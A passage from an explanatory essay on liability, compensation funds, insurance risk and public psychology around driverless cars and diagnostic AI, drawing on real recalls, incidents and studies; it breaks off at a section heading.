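| Payment | About $138,000 on average in 2025 | Usually under $10,000 | £120,000 |
| Lawsuits against the maker | Only after using the program, with strict limits | Usually barred | Allowed |

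### A levy on driverless miles

An AI fund modeled on the American vaccine program would charge makers for each mile driven or scan read, and pay for a published list of injuries regardless of fault. For a driverless car, the list could include any physical injury in a crash that the car's sensors recorded. The fund could pay medical bills within a month and settle disputes about future earnings later.

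Suppose the fund covers everyone injured in crashes involving a driverless fleet as safe as Waymo's, and the average payments are as follows.

| Per billion driverless miles | Crashes | Assumed payment per crash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor or moderate injury | 660 | $30,000 | $19.8 million |
| Serious injury or death | 10 | $1.5 million | $15 million |
| All injury crashes | 670 | | $34.8 million |

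The payments come to 3.5 cents a mile. If lawyers received 31% of the fund's spending, as in the vaccine program, the levy would have to be about five cents. If they received 7%, the share estimated in one study for true no-fault, it would be 3.7 cents. The assumed rate of serious crashes is based on only about three such crashes, and the true rate could plausibly be almost three times as high. At that rate, and with lawyers receiving 31%, the levy would be about nine cents.

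Five cents is only slightly less than the six cents Brad Templeton estimated for insuring human driving, so a commuter would see almost no price advantage, even though Waymo's cars crash far less often. If human drivers in the same cities paid into the fund on the same terms, their levy would be about 61 cents. A fund that covers only AI might reassure makers but would do little to make people switch.

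Choosing what to put on the list would be harder for scans. Suppose 1,000 women have mammograms, five have cancer, and the software finds four of the five cancers. If the fund paid $200,000 for every missed cancer, the levy would be $200 a scan, possibly more than the scan costs. If it paid only when a careful radiologist would have seen the tumour, and that were true of one miss in ten, the levy would fall to $20. To apply that rule fairly, the fund could mix the disputed scan with ordinary ones and have several radiologists read them all without knowing which one was disputed.

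In return for the levy, makers would get some protection from lawsuits, but they should probably lose it if they hide crash data or keep using software they know is dangerous. The vaccine law similarly allows punitive damages against a maker that commits fraud or deliberately withholds information.

### Funds for harm nobody could foresee

Pearl's proposed fund for automated vehicles resembles the vaccine program, but its tax on each vehicle is a poor substitute for a levy per mile. A tax of $530 per vehicle would come to less than a fifth of a cent per mile for a taxi driven 300,000 miles, and twice that rate for a private car driven half as far. Totaro and Raso's mileage charge avoids this problem.

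*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) proposes a broader approach that would keep ordinary liability but add AI guarantee schemes, modelled on those that protect customers when a financial firm fails. Courts generally hold people liable only for harm they could have foreseen, and some AI systems behave in ways that even their makers couldn't predict, so a victim might have nobody to sue successfully. The schemes would pay when a lawsuit was too uncertain, complex or expensive, and the AI industry would provide at least part of the money.

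This makes more sense for unfamiliar kinds of harm than for driving or diagnosis. Makers can easily foresee that a driverless car might hit a cyclist or that software that reads scans might miss a tumour. The schemes could also discourage makers from looking for hidden faults in their systems, because a maker would pay in full for foreseeable harm but share the cost of unforeseeable harm with the whole industry. Charging each maker for the claims its own systems cause would reduce that problem.

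### Where the comparison breaks down

The 1986 Act dealt with a supply crisis that makers of driverless cars don't face. Vaccine makers were leaving the market, while Waymo is expanding under ordinary liability law. An occasional huge verdict would be a serious expense for Waymo, but far less than 200 times its sales. Small companies may need more help, but insurance or a cap on the fund's yearly charges could provide it without stopping victims from suing.

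Regulators approve a vaccine before it goes on sale, and its design may then stay the same for decades. The DTP vaccine that Hannah Bruesewitz received was first approved in 1948, with further approvals in 1953 and 1970, and was produced until 1998. Driving software, by contrast, can change several times a year. American carmakers have traditionally certified their own vehicles, so no federal approval process exists to replace the pressure of lawsuits. Diagnostic software is closer to vaccines because the Food and Drug Administration reviews much of it before sale. An AI fund could protect companies from lawsuits only if they test each major update and report the results, but the vaccine program offers no model for such a system.

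Vaccine injuries are also harder to trace to their cause than car injuries, where the cause is usually clear. A child who has a seizure after a shot might have had one anyway, so the program has to presume causation based on timing. Harm from a missed tumour is more like a vaccine injury, because it is hard to separate from the harm the disease would have caused even with a timely diagnosis.

Reiss argues that vaccinated people deserve an easier path to compensation because they help protect everyone else. This reasoning fits a child who must be vaccinated to attend school better than a passenger who takes a driverless taxi because it is cheap. A cyclist hit by that taxi never chose the technology, but whether society owes the cyclist more because driverless cars save other people is a separate question. The vaccine program itself doesn't strictly follow Reiss's reasoning. Flu shots account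 for three-quarters of its awards on petitions filed from 2006 to 2024, and most adults who get them do so by choice.

The flat tax is the part least worth copying. Suppose two makers' cars drive equal distances, and one maker's cars cause 3.5 cents of covered injuries a mile while the other's cause 14 cents. A flat tax would charge both makers 8.75 cents a mile, so the safer one would subsidise the more dangerous one. An AI fund could avoid this by basing each maker's tax on its own injury record, as workers' compensation partly does with employers' premiums.

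### The cost of refusing

American states have long required children to have certain vaccines before starting school, with exemptions for medical reasons and often for religious ones. A family that refuses without an exemption has to educate the child some other way. The rule is the closest parallel to a human-work surcharge because it puts a burden on families that refuse, without making vaccines cheaper or forcing anyone to have them.

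The rule that keeps unvaccinated children out of school applies where one child could infect many others. A surcharge on human driving could likewise apply on crowded streets where driverless taxis are available, and exempt people whose trips the taxis can't serve. A surcharge can also be more precise than exclusion, since it can match the harm each driver causes.

The case for pressing nearly everyone to comply is stronger for vaccines than for self-driving software. As the U.S. Supreme Court noted, vaccines prevent outbreaks only if a large share of the population has them, so a modest number of refusals can undo much of the benefit for everyone else. Driving has no such threshold, because each mile driven by safer software instead of a person prevents some harm, even if most people still drive themselves. A city could therefore let people keep driving if they pay for the harm they cause.

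## What new failures come with safer AI?

An AI system that causes less harm than people do can still cause harm in new ways. It can make mistakes that almost no person would make, repeat one mistake across thousands of cars, or stop working everywhere at once. The people around it may lose skills or pay less attention. The average crash rate can stay low despite all of this, but insurers need larger reserves, and governments have a reason to make sure some people can still do the work.

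Six events since 2023 show several of these failures in practice. Companies and public agencies have reported two people injured in total across these events.

| Event | Vehicles recalled | People hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise car drags a pedestrian, October 2023 | 950 | 1, seriously |
| Waymo cars pass stopped school buses, from September 2025 | 3,067 | None reported |
| Power cut stalls Waymo cars in San Francisco, December 2025 | — | None reported |
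| Waymo car hits a child in Santa Monica, January 2026 | — | 1, with minor injuries |
| Waymo car drives into flood water, April 2026 | 3,791 | None reported |
| Waymo cars enter freeway construction zones, from April 2026 | 3,871 | None reported |

### A car that pulled over

On October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the crash for a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Most human drivers would have stayed stopped after running someone over.

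In its recall report, Cruise estimated that a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Human drivers in Waymo's cities are in a crash with a serious injury about once every five million miles. A driverless car can therefore make an error no person would make and still be safer on average than human drivers, if the error is rare enough. California still suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash and accused the company of misrepresenting its cars' safety, and General Motors stopped funding the business the following year.

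The crash in Santa Monica may not have been a new kind of failure. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026), the US car safety regulator. Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before hitting the child, and that an attentive person would have hit the child at about 14. A car at 14 miles an hour has more than five times the energy it has at 6. But Waymo's comparison starts when the child appeared, and a careful driver passing double-parked cars at drop-off time might already have been going slower than 17.

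### The same mistake in every car

In September 2025 Waymo gave its fleet new software that changed how the cars predict what others on the road will do. The software then treated some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on while its red lights were still flashing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), all 3,067 cars had the fault. Police issued 12 citations. No car hit anyone, but one in Austin drove on while a student was crossing.

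People also pass stopped school buses, and Waymo considered how often they do before deciding on a recall. But this fault put children at risk wherever Waymo drove near schools, not just on one route as an impatient driver would. As with Abbott's hypothetical cars that hit more white cars, a better average is little comfort to the group that bears the new risk.

Waymo could also correct every car at once, which nobody can do with human drivers. Its engineers found the cause in October and updated the whole fleet between November 5 and 17. After an empty car drove into flood water on a 40-mile-an-hour road in April 2026, Waymo barred its cars from roads at risk of similar flooding the same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

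A fast fix may not work. The NTSB, a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining cases of Waymos passing Austin school buses in January 2026, two months after the update. In November NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo finished installing it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

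Waymo's trouble on freeways followed a similar course. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes how, on May 18, 2026, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. Waymo stopped using freeways, updated its software and returned in late June. Then three cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. California banned Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that nobody was hurt and no cars collided near Burlingame.

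The company then stopped using freeways in every market, though California's order covered only that state. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, counts five areas where it had been driving on them. Pausing was probably right, but it means that a fault exposed near San Francisco can suspend a service in Miami. Waymo's published crash comparison also leaves out these failures because it excludes freeways.

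Companies can limit the damage by trying new software on a few cars first, but this protects well only against common faults. In a week, 5% of Waymo's fleet drives about 200,000 miles, so a fault that shows up once every 50,000 miles would appear about four times. A fault as rare as Cruise's, with one serious crash every 10 million miles, would take about a year to show up in the same cars. Across the whole fleet, it would show up in less than three weeks, but only through a serious crash.

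### When the traffic lights went out

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars sat in the road waiting.

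The San Francisco County Transportation Authority counted over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That would be about half of Waymo's national fleet, so the total probably includes some cars more than once. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that these stalls lasted at least two minutes and that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles.

Seventy operators can be plenty on an ordinary day. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once every two hours, and each request takes a minute to answer. About seven operators would be busy at any time. If every car starts asking once every ten minutes, 80 requests arrive each minute and 70 operators can answer only 70. The queue grows by ten a minute, so 600 cars are waiting after an hour. Philip Koopman, who researches self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the company's operational management had failed, not its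 software.

At least three cars got in the way of emergency crews, according to SFCTA. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline. A Waymo representative later told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances," according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

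Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, points out that crash statistics don't capture blocked ambulances. Liability law may not account for them either. The patient would have to prove that the 40-minute delay made the illness worse, and that the ambulance would otherwise have got through a city whose traffic lights were out. If most such patients never sue, the delay is an external cost of AI driving that the charge of about 7 cents a mile calculated earlier leaves out. California addresses the problem more directly. A 2024 state law gave companies until July 2026 to set up a phone line that connects first responders to a person within 30 seconds, according to KQED.

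A larger disaster could be much worse. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility that hundreds of robotaxis could freeze after an earthquake, flood or fire. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, notes that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so workers may have to move them in a particular order. That is hard for a company whose remote staff handle each car separately.

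An attacker could stop a fleet. In 2015 two security researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet while a journalist was driving it on a highway. Nobody was hurt, but Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Ordinary cars like the Jeep also face this danger, but the person driving one can often still brake or steer, while an empty robotaxi has no one inside to do so.

### Ten thousand cars and one bug

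Insurers cope with accidents by covering many people whose accidents have little to do with each other. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 vehicles, and each has a 1% chance a year of a $50,000 claim. It expects 100 claims costing $5 million. The standard deviation, which measures how far the yearly total typically strays from that average, is

*SD* = *s* × √(*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*))

where *n* is the number of vehicles, *s* is the standard deviation for one vehicle, and *ρ* is the correlation between the claims of any two vehicles. For one vehicle, *s* is $50,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about $4,975. If claims are independent, *ρ* is zero and the standard deviation is $4,975 × 100, about $0.5 million. If *ρ* is 0.01, the term in brackets grows from 1 to about 101, and the standard deviation is about $5 million.

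Even a correlation of 0.01 between vehicles' losses matters to an insurer covering 10,000 of them, because they form about 50 million pairs and each pair adds a little to the variance of total losses. Covering more vehicles doesn't diversify this risk away.

| Vehicles | Expected claims | SD, independent | SD, correlation of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| 10,000 | $5 million | $0.5 million | $5 million |
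| 1 million | $500 million | $5 million | $500 million |

As the fleet grows, the uncertainty shrinks from 100% of expected claims to 1% if claims are independent, but stays at about 100% if they are correlated.

One bad software update every 20 years could produce a correlation of that size. In the 19 good years, 0.77% of the vehicles would have a claim, costing $3.9 million a year. In the bad year, 5.3% would have a claim, costing about $27 million. The average would still be $5 million a year.

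The insurer of the independent vehicles needs about $1.3 million beyond its expected claims to pay every claim in 99.5% of years, while the insurer of the correlated vehicles needs about $23 million. If investors want 8% a year for tying up that money, it adds about $10 per vehicle to the independent fleet's premium and $185 to the correlated fleet's, on top of $500 in expected claims. Two fleets with identical average losses can therefore have different premiums, and the difference reflects a real cost that buyers should face.

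The insurer could pay a reinsurer to take losses above $10 million. In the bad year the reinsurer would pay about $17 million, so a fair price is about $840,000 a year, or $84 a vehicle, before its own costs and profit. Reinsurers can charge less for this because they also cover hurricanes and factory fires, which are unrelated to driving software. But if one program drove most of a country's cars, a single fault could cost more than the reinsurers could pay. The government might then have to promise to cover the rest, as the United States has done for terrorism since 2002, and if it charged nothing for that promise, it would be subsidising AI driving.

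Human drivers' claims aren't independent either, since a snowstorm or a pandemic affects many of them at once. But if their claim rate varied by a tenth from year to year, the correlation would be only about 0.0001, and the standard deviation would be about $0.7 million.

Nobody knows the right correlation for a driverless fleet. Waymo's school-bus and freeway faults affected thousands of cars but have caused no reported injuries, so a fault can spread widely without producing many claims. Insurers still have to plan for the possibility of a $27 million year, though no robotaxi fleet has had one yet.

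### Doctors after the software

People who work with AI every day may get worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this at four centres in Poland that began using AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the centres introduced AI, the doctors used it for only some patients.

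The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the change and the three months after it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before, and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. At those rates, doctors would find a growth to remove in 60 fewer of every 1,000 patients. The six-point drop has a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

If the drop is real, the doctors had probably come to rely on the software to point things out and searched less carefully without it. But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. The centres did about 74% more colonoscopies in the second period than in the first, counting the 734 done with AI, so the doctors may have been busier. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, which was also lower than the doctors' rate before AI was introduced. The later patients may therefore have had fewer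 adenomas to find, or the doctors may have been rushing every colonoscopy, with or without AI. The study is still a good reason to test for lost skill, though it can't be used to estimate reliably how much skill a radiologist or driver would lose.

If doctors lose some of their skill by relying on AI, the loss matters most when the software stops working. The hospital would then have no AI and less skilled doctors than it had before it bought the AI. Younger doctors who have never worked without it might do even worse.

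### Drivers who rely on the other car

A driver who knows that the self-driving car ahead has excellent brakes and never gets distracted has less reason to be careful near it. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2020) models how liability law affects how careful drivers are. In the model, a lawmaker sets the rules, one carmaker decides how good its cars' sensors will be, and drivers then decide how much care to take. Each of them weighs the burden of being careful against the losses from crashes.

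In the simulations, the chance that an encounter between a driver and an automated car ends in a crash is

1 ÷ (10*a* + 10*d* + 1)

where *a* is the automated car's level of care and *d* is the driver's. Suppose a driver raises *d* from 0.5 to 0.6. If *a* is 0.5, the chance of a crash falls from 9.1% to 8.3%. If *a* is 1.5, it falls only from 4.8% to 4.5%. The same effort now prevents less than a third as many crashes, so the driver makes less of it.

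When the two cars crash, the law divides the loss between the driver and the carmaker. The driver's share is

*ka* ÷ (*ka* + *d*)

where *k* measures how strict the law is with drivers compared with carmakers. If the automated car takes twice as much care as the driver and *k* is 1, the driver pays two thirds of the loss. Doubling *k* raises the driver's share to 80%, and halving it lowers the share to 50%.

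In the main simulation, drivers took less care around automated cars than around each other. Because the carmaker kept improving its cars, drivers' care kept falling until about 70% of cars were automated. Total crashes still fell as automated cars spread, since the drivers' carelessness offset only part of the safety gain. But when the carmaker cared much more about saving money on sensors than about crashes, crashes became more common until about 40% of cars were automated.

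The lawmaker did best by being stricter with drivers while automated cars were a minority, and stricter with the carmaker once they passed half of all cars. Being stricter with the carmaker made automated cars drive more carefully and human drivers less carefully.

A result from Di and colleagues counts against Abbott's plan to judge people more harshly and makers more gently. In one version of their model, crashes involving automated cars made the public less willing to buy them. Automated cars ended up with 28% of the market when the law was five times as strict with drivers as with the maker, and 36% when that ratio was reversed, because the maker built safer cars and people worried less. But buyers in this version respond only to crashes, not to price, and Abbott's plan works mainly through price. The model shows a real risk in treating makers leniently, but not whether that risk outweighs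 the effect of a lower price.

The model also has only one carmaker and assumes drivers can always tell which cars are automated. The size of its results deserves little weight. The researchers tried to match the model to a crash rate of 8% in risky encounters between human drivers, but the figures they cite, 69 crashes in 8,295 incidents, come to 0.8%.

### Keeping people in reserve

A surcharge on human work makes an AI outage more disruptive, because it leaves fewer people able to step in. Suppose people in a city make 100,000 car trips a day, 60,000 of them by robotaxi. If the robotaxis stopped, human drivers could cover half of those 60,000 trips, leaving 30,000 unmade. A surcharge then moves 30,000 more trips to robotaxis. Residents sell their cars and taxi drivers find other jobs, so in an outage the remaining drivers could cover only 5,000 of the 90,000 robotaxi trips, leaving 85,000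 unmade.

If each missed trip costs $50, the surcharge adds $2.75 million to the cost of each day without robotaxis. But it also moves 30,000 trips a day to robotaxis. At five miles a trip, and using the earlier estimate that AI driving does 30 cents less harm a mile than human driving, that prevents about $16.4 million of harm a year.

| Days without robotaxis | Extra outage cost a year | Share of the safety gain lost |
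|---|---|---|
| One every two years | $1.4 million | 8% |
| One a year | $2.75 million | 17% |
| Six a year | $16.5 million | All of it |

If outages stop self-driving cars for one day every two years, the surcharge on human drivers should be about 2.5 cents a mile lower than the 30-cent difference would justify. This correction is small, so the risk of an outage is a weak argument against charging drivers for harm, but it is a good argument against making nearly all of them stop driving. The last human drivers are the most valuable in an outage because few others can replace them. Some trips are also worth far more than the $50 average, such as a nurse's trip to a hospital.

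Instead of lowering the surcharge, the city could charge robotaxi companies for the outages they cause. The price difference would be the same, and the companies would have a reason to hire more remote staff and test updates more carefully. A second company with different software would also help, since a bug in one fleet's software wouldn't stop the other. It would help less in a power cut, when both fleets would face the same dark traffic lights.

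Hospitals can keep people in practice more cheaply than cities can. A hospital could have its radiologists read one scan in ten before they see the software's answer, which would maintain their skill and reveal any decline. The number of radiologists it needs in reserve depends on how long its patients can wait. If the software fails for a day, a routine mammogram can wait until next week, but a scan for a suspected stroke can't wait an hour. So a surcharge on unaided reading could safely be higher for screening than for emergency care.

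## Does it matter that the people saved cannot be named?

In the earlier example, switching to AI saves 70 people a year and kills 10 who would otherwise have lived. The families of those 10 can sue, and a jury will see photographs of the dead. None of the 70 will learn that a human driver would have killed them, so nobody argues for them in court. Experiments can test whether this difference sways jurors, judges and customers, but whether the law should take it into account is a moral question.

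The economist Thomas Schelling contrasted two cases in his 1968 essay *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*. If a six-year-old girl needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will prolong her life until Christmas, strangers send in a flood of money. But if Massachusetts hospitals deteriorate for lack of a sales tax and slightly more patients die, "not many will drop a tear or reach for their checkbooks." The girl is an identified victim, a known person in danger. The additional patients who die are statistical lives, because nobody can say who they are.

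Hospitals can sometimes name the people their software saves. If the software marks a tumour that a radiologist has already missed, the patient knows what happened and can tell others. A cyclist whom a driverless car avoids can't tell whether the car saved them, because a human driver might have stopped too.

### All 25, or 25 out of 50,000

Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, tested four reasons why people might care more about identified victims. People may know more about them, their deaths may be more certain, rescuers may be able to save a larger share of those in danger, or the event that put them in danger may already have happened.

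The first study had 127 participants, mostly students. One question compared a program that would save 25 of the 50,000 people killed on American roads each year with one that would save all 25 people killed at a single interchange. Among the 86 people who rated the programs separately, 51% gave the interchange program higher priority and 15% the national one. Another 41 people compared the two directly, and again about half chose the interchange, which suggests the preference was deliberate. Personal details made no detectable difference. Participants gave no more priority to an injured secretary on her way to visit her parents than to an anonymous victim.

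In the second study, 121 visitors to Pittsburgh's airport rated a project that would save two pedestrians a year at one intersection. They rated it 0.91 points higher on a ten-point scale when those two were half of the four deaths at that intersection than when they were two of 1,700 deaths across Pennsylvania. The result was borderline statistically significant, but it agrees with the first study.

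People may see the 10 new victims differently from the 70 people saved because a dead plaintiff is one death in a group of one, while the 70 are a tiny share of everyone on the road. But the share depends entirely on how we define the group. Jenni and Loewenstein imagine a flu vaccine that will kill 10 people who have a sensitivity nobody can detect beforehand. They find it hard to defend treating those deaths differently from 10 random deaths, although they allow that a group defined by geography or a sensitive demographic trait might be an exception.

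### An effect that failed to reappear

People may care more about a victim merely because it is already settled who the victim is. *Helping a victim or helping the victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) reports a laboratory study in which people were more willing to compensate others for losing money if the losers had already been determined than if they were about to be. Participants learned nothing personal about the losers in either case.

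In the best-known experiments, on charitable giving, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007, *Sympathy and callousness*) paid people $5 to answer a survey and then asked them for a donation. People gave an average of $2.83 when the appeal described one hungry girl, and $1.17 when it gave statistics about millions of hungry people. Other participants, who were told beforehand that people tend to give inconsistently in this way, gave the girl only $1.36 and the larger group $1.26, hardly more than the $1.17 it got without the warning. If jurors react similarly, a lawyer who tells them about the 70 people saved might make them less generous to the plaintiff without making them care about the 70.

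Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, could not reproduce the 2007 result with a much larger sample. Identifying the victim explained essentially none of the variation in giving, at most about 0.3%. The donations were hypothetical, however, and people may behave differently with real money. In another experiment, 2,003 Americans were no more willing to contribute to a single identified victim than to a single unidentified one.

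Researchers who combined 41 earlier studies found that identifying a victim had a small effect on whether people helped. The correlation was 0.05, equivalent to 52.5% of people helping an identified victim and 47.5% helping an unidentified one. The effect appeared mainly in appeals for money that showed a photograph of a single poor child, a very different setting from a damages trial.

The identifiable victim effect could help explain why nobody in the courtroom mentions the 70 people saved. But even a strong effect couldn't explain why jurors might be harsher on software than on a driver, because a drunk driver's victim also has a name and a photograph.

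### Smoke alarms that start fires

A better explanation for harsher treatment of AI may be that people especially dislike being harmed by something meant to protect them. Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff called this betrayal aversion in 2003. They found that people awarded more punitive damages to the victims of a fire when a smoke alarm had caused it than when a refrigerator had, according to Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*

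Koehler and Gershoff also offered people two vaccines. One had a 2% chance of failing to work. The other had a 1% chance of failing, but also a 0.01% chance of causing harm. Many people chose the first. Among 10,000 people, the first vaccine would leave 200 unprotected, while the second would leave 100 unprotected and harm one. Those who chose the first were therefore accepting 100 more unprotected people to avoid one person being harmed by the vaccine. By that standard, they would reject AI that saves only seven people for each new victim.

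The preference is common but not universal. *Vaccine Hesitancy and Betrayal Aversion* (2022) describes a 2021 experiment in which over a third of 888 Americans were averse to betrayal. This aversion lowered willingness to be vaccinated by 8% to 26%, depending on the kind of betrayal.

In *Betrayal aversion is reasonable*, Koehler and Gershoff (2005) defended this attitude against the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who had treated it as a misleading rule of thumb. It seems reasonable to punish a company more heavily for breaking a promise of safety, but it is harder to see why anyone should accept twice the risk to avoid being betrayed.

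A taxi is for getting somewhere, so a crash may feel like less of a betrayal than a fire started by a smoke alarm would. Advertising the car's safety could change that. Marchant and Bazzi warn in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* that makers need to tell the public how safe their cars are, but that the same claims could make jurors angrier after a crash. Software that looks for tumours is only for protection, so betrayal aversion may be a bigger problem in diagnosis than in driving.

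### Judges and the driverless car

The most direct evidence on verdicts comes from experiments with trial judges. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, gave 967 American judges descriptions of accidents that differed only in whether a person or software was driving. In one experiment, the judges assigned more responsibility to software than to a human driver, and in the other, they awarded more compensation for the same injury when software had caused it. The defendant was the same in both versions of the damages case, so the judges weren't just making a richer company pay more.

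Drivers may also escape some of the blame. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, an experiment with 396 people about cars hitting pedestrians, participants put little blame on the user of a fully autonomous car and a lot on its maker and the government. *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, from the Society for Risk Analysis, reports an experiment in which people blamed the automation and its maker more than the driver even when a human was supervising. That is a problem for companies such as Tesla, whose customers are supposed to supervise the car.

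Makers may even face blame for crashes that someone else caused. Julian De Freitas and colleagues, in *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, asked people about crashes in which the driverless car was not at fault. Participants still held its maker more liable than the driver or the maker of an ordinary car in the same position. The driverless car drew their attention, and they imagined how it might have avoided the crash. In 2017 a motorcyclist ran into a self-driving Cruise car in San Francisco. The police report blamed only the motorcyclist, but General Motors settled his lawsuit on terms that his lawyer called satisfactory. Marchant and Bazzi doubt that a lawyer would have taken the case if a person had been driving.

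Some of this harshness is justified. Marchant and Bazzi think a human driver would probably also have killed the woman Uber's test car hit in Arizona. But the car's sensors had reportedly detected her six seconds before the crash, and Uber had switched off its automatic braking. People can fairly ask why the car didn't stop without being prejudiced against machines. The harshness Rachlinski and Wistrich found is harder to excuse, because the two drivers did exactly the same thing.

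Jurors also have trouble with rates. In an experiment that Marchant and Bazzi cite, people judged a chemical company with two accidents in 10,000 trips to be no more reckless than one with two accidents in 50,000. This mistake may help a small driverless fleet, which has few crashes, but it would hurt a large one. If Waymo drove ten times as far at its present crash rate, it would have about 1,830 injury crashes instead of 183, and a juror who ignored the mileage would think it had become ten times as dangerous.

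Jurors may also punish a company for counting statistical lives at all. In 1999 a jury awarded $4.9 billion against General Motors after a drunk driver hit one of its cars from behind and the people inside were badly burned. The company had rejected a safer fuel tank that would have cost $8.59 more per vehicle. The jury saw a 1973 memo in which a young engineer weighed the cost of a safer tank against the deaths it would prevent, although there is no evidence that the company relied on it. Mock jurors have since imposed punitive damages more often on companies that made such calculations. They also imposed larger damages when the company had put a higher value on life, even though a higher value leads a company to spend more on safety.

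A maker that wrote down "70 saved, 10 killed" would therefore create evidence against itself. But a maker that doesn't estimate the 10 deaths will find it harder to prevent them. A law could require every maker to report such estimates to a regulator, so that a jury couldn't treat having made one as a sign of callousness.

These experiments make it likely that courts will treat software somewhat more harshly than people for the same mistake. How much more is unclear, because reading a short description is very different from sitting through a trial. Any difference would raise makers' insurance premiums, which already have to allow for very large verdicts.

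### Safer than the average driver, or safer than me?

Customers may also demand more safety from software than from people. Shariff and colleagues asked 1,745 Americans how safe a ride-hailing car would have to be before they would get in. Only 11% would ride in a driverless car that had 10% fewer accidents than the average driver. At the higher levels of safety, more people would accept a human driver than a driverless car with the same record.

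Most people also thought they drove very well. The median participant believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The scale didn't let anyone say they were worse than average, which pushed the answers up. Most drivers can also have fewer accidents than average, because a dangerous minority raises the average. But a second survey asked 896 people to rank themselves against other drivers. Only half of drivers can be safer than the median driver, yet the median participant claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers.

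The people who rated their own driving highest also wanted the safest software. In a third study, with 1,925 people, the researchers told half of them that most people overrate themselves. Those participants lowered their self-ratings from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st and accepted a less safe human driver, but didn't detectably lower their demands on the driverless car. On average across the whole study, people wanted a driverless car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%.

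Drivers' overconfidence would hold back adoption of a car that was only slightly safer than people, but it is a weaker explanation for why anyone turns down Waymo. A driver who believes they have 66% fewer crashes than average should still expect a car with 82% fewer to crash about half as often as they do. A Chinese survey that Marchant and Bazzi cite found that people would tolerate driverless cars four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, and Waymo's injury record already meets that standard. They would broadly accept the cars only if they were about 100 times as safe.

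Few participants in these studies had ever ridden in the kind of car they were asked about. Many people now ride in Waymo's cars, regardless of what they might have said in a survey. Most Americans still live where no driverless taxi operates, and that probably slows adoption more than psychology does.

### When everyone's risk falls

Suppose the 100 deaths happen each year in a city of a million people who all face the same danger. AI cuts each person's yearly risk of death from 10 in 100,000 to 4 in 100,000. Nobody can say in advance who the 10 new victims will be.

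If every life counts the same, switching to AI is right because 40 deaths are better than 100. The switch can also be defended without adding up lives, because each resident, thinking only of their own safety, would choose AI. Any of the 10 would have agreed if asked the day before. In *Should We Wish Well to All?* (2016), the philosopher Caspar Hare argues that moral theories go wrong when they forbid doing what is best in expectation for everybody.

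Contractualists, who judge a policy by whether anyone could reasonably reject it, compare people's complaints one at a time. A new victim's complaint looks very strong, since that person loses everything. Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) argues for weighing such complaints before anyone knows the outcome. In one of its cases, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a permanent limp. The other gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of escaping unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. About 1,000 children will die if doctors use the second vaccine, but it may still be the better choice for every child.

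Someone could object that those 1,000 deaths are practically certain, and that a child's complaint shouldn't shrink because nobody knows the child's name yet. This objection is serious when the alternative to those deaths is a limp, but much weaker against AI that prevents deaths. Even if complaints are measured afterwards, each of the 70 people saved would have lost as much as each of the 10 killed. The objection would be strong if the software killed 10 people and saved nobody, but shortened a million commutes by ten minutes.

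### When walkers bear the risk

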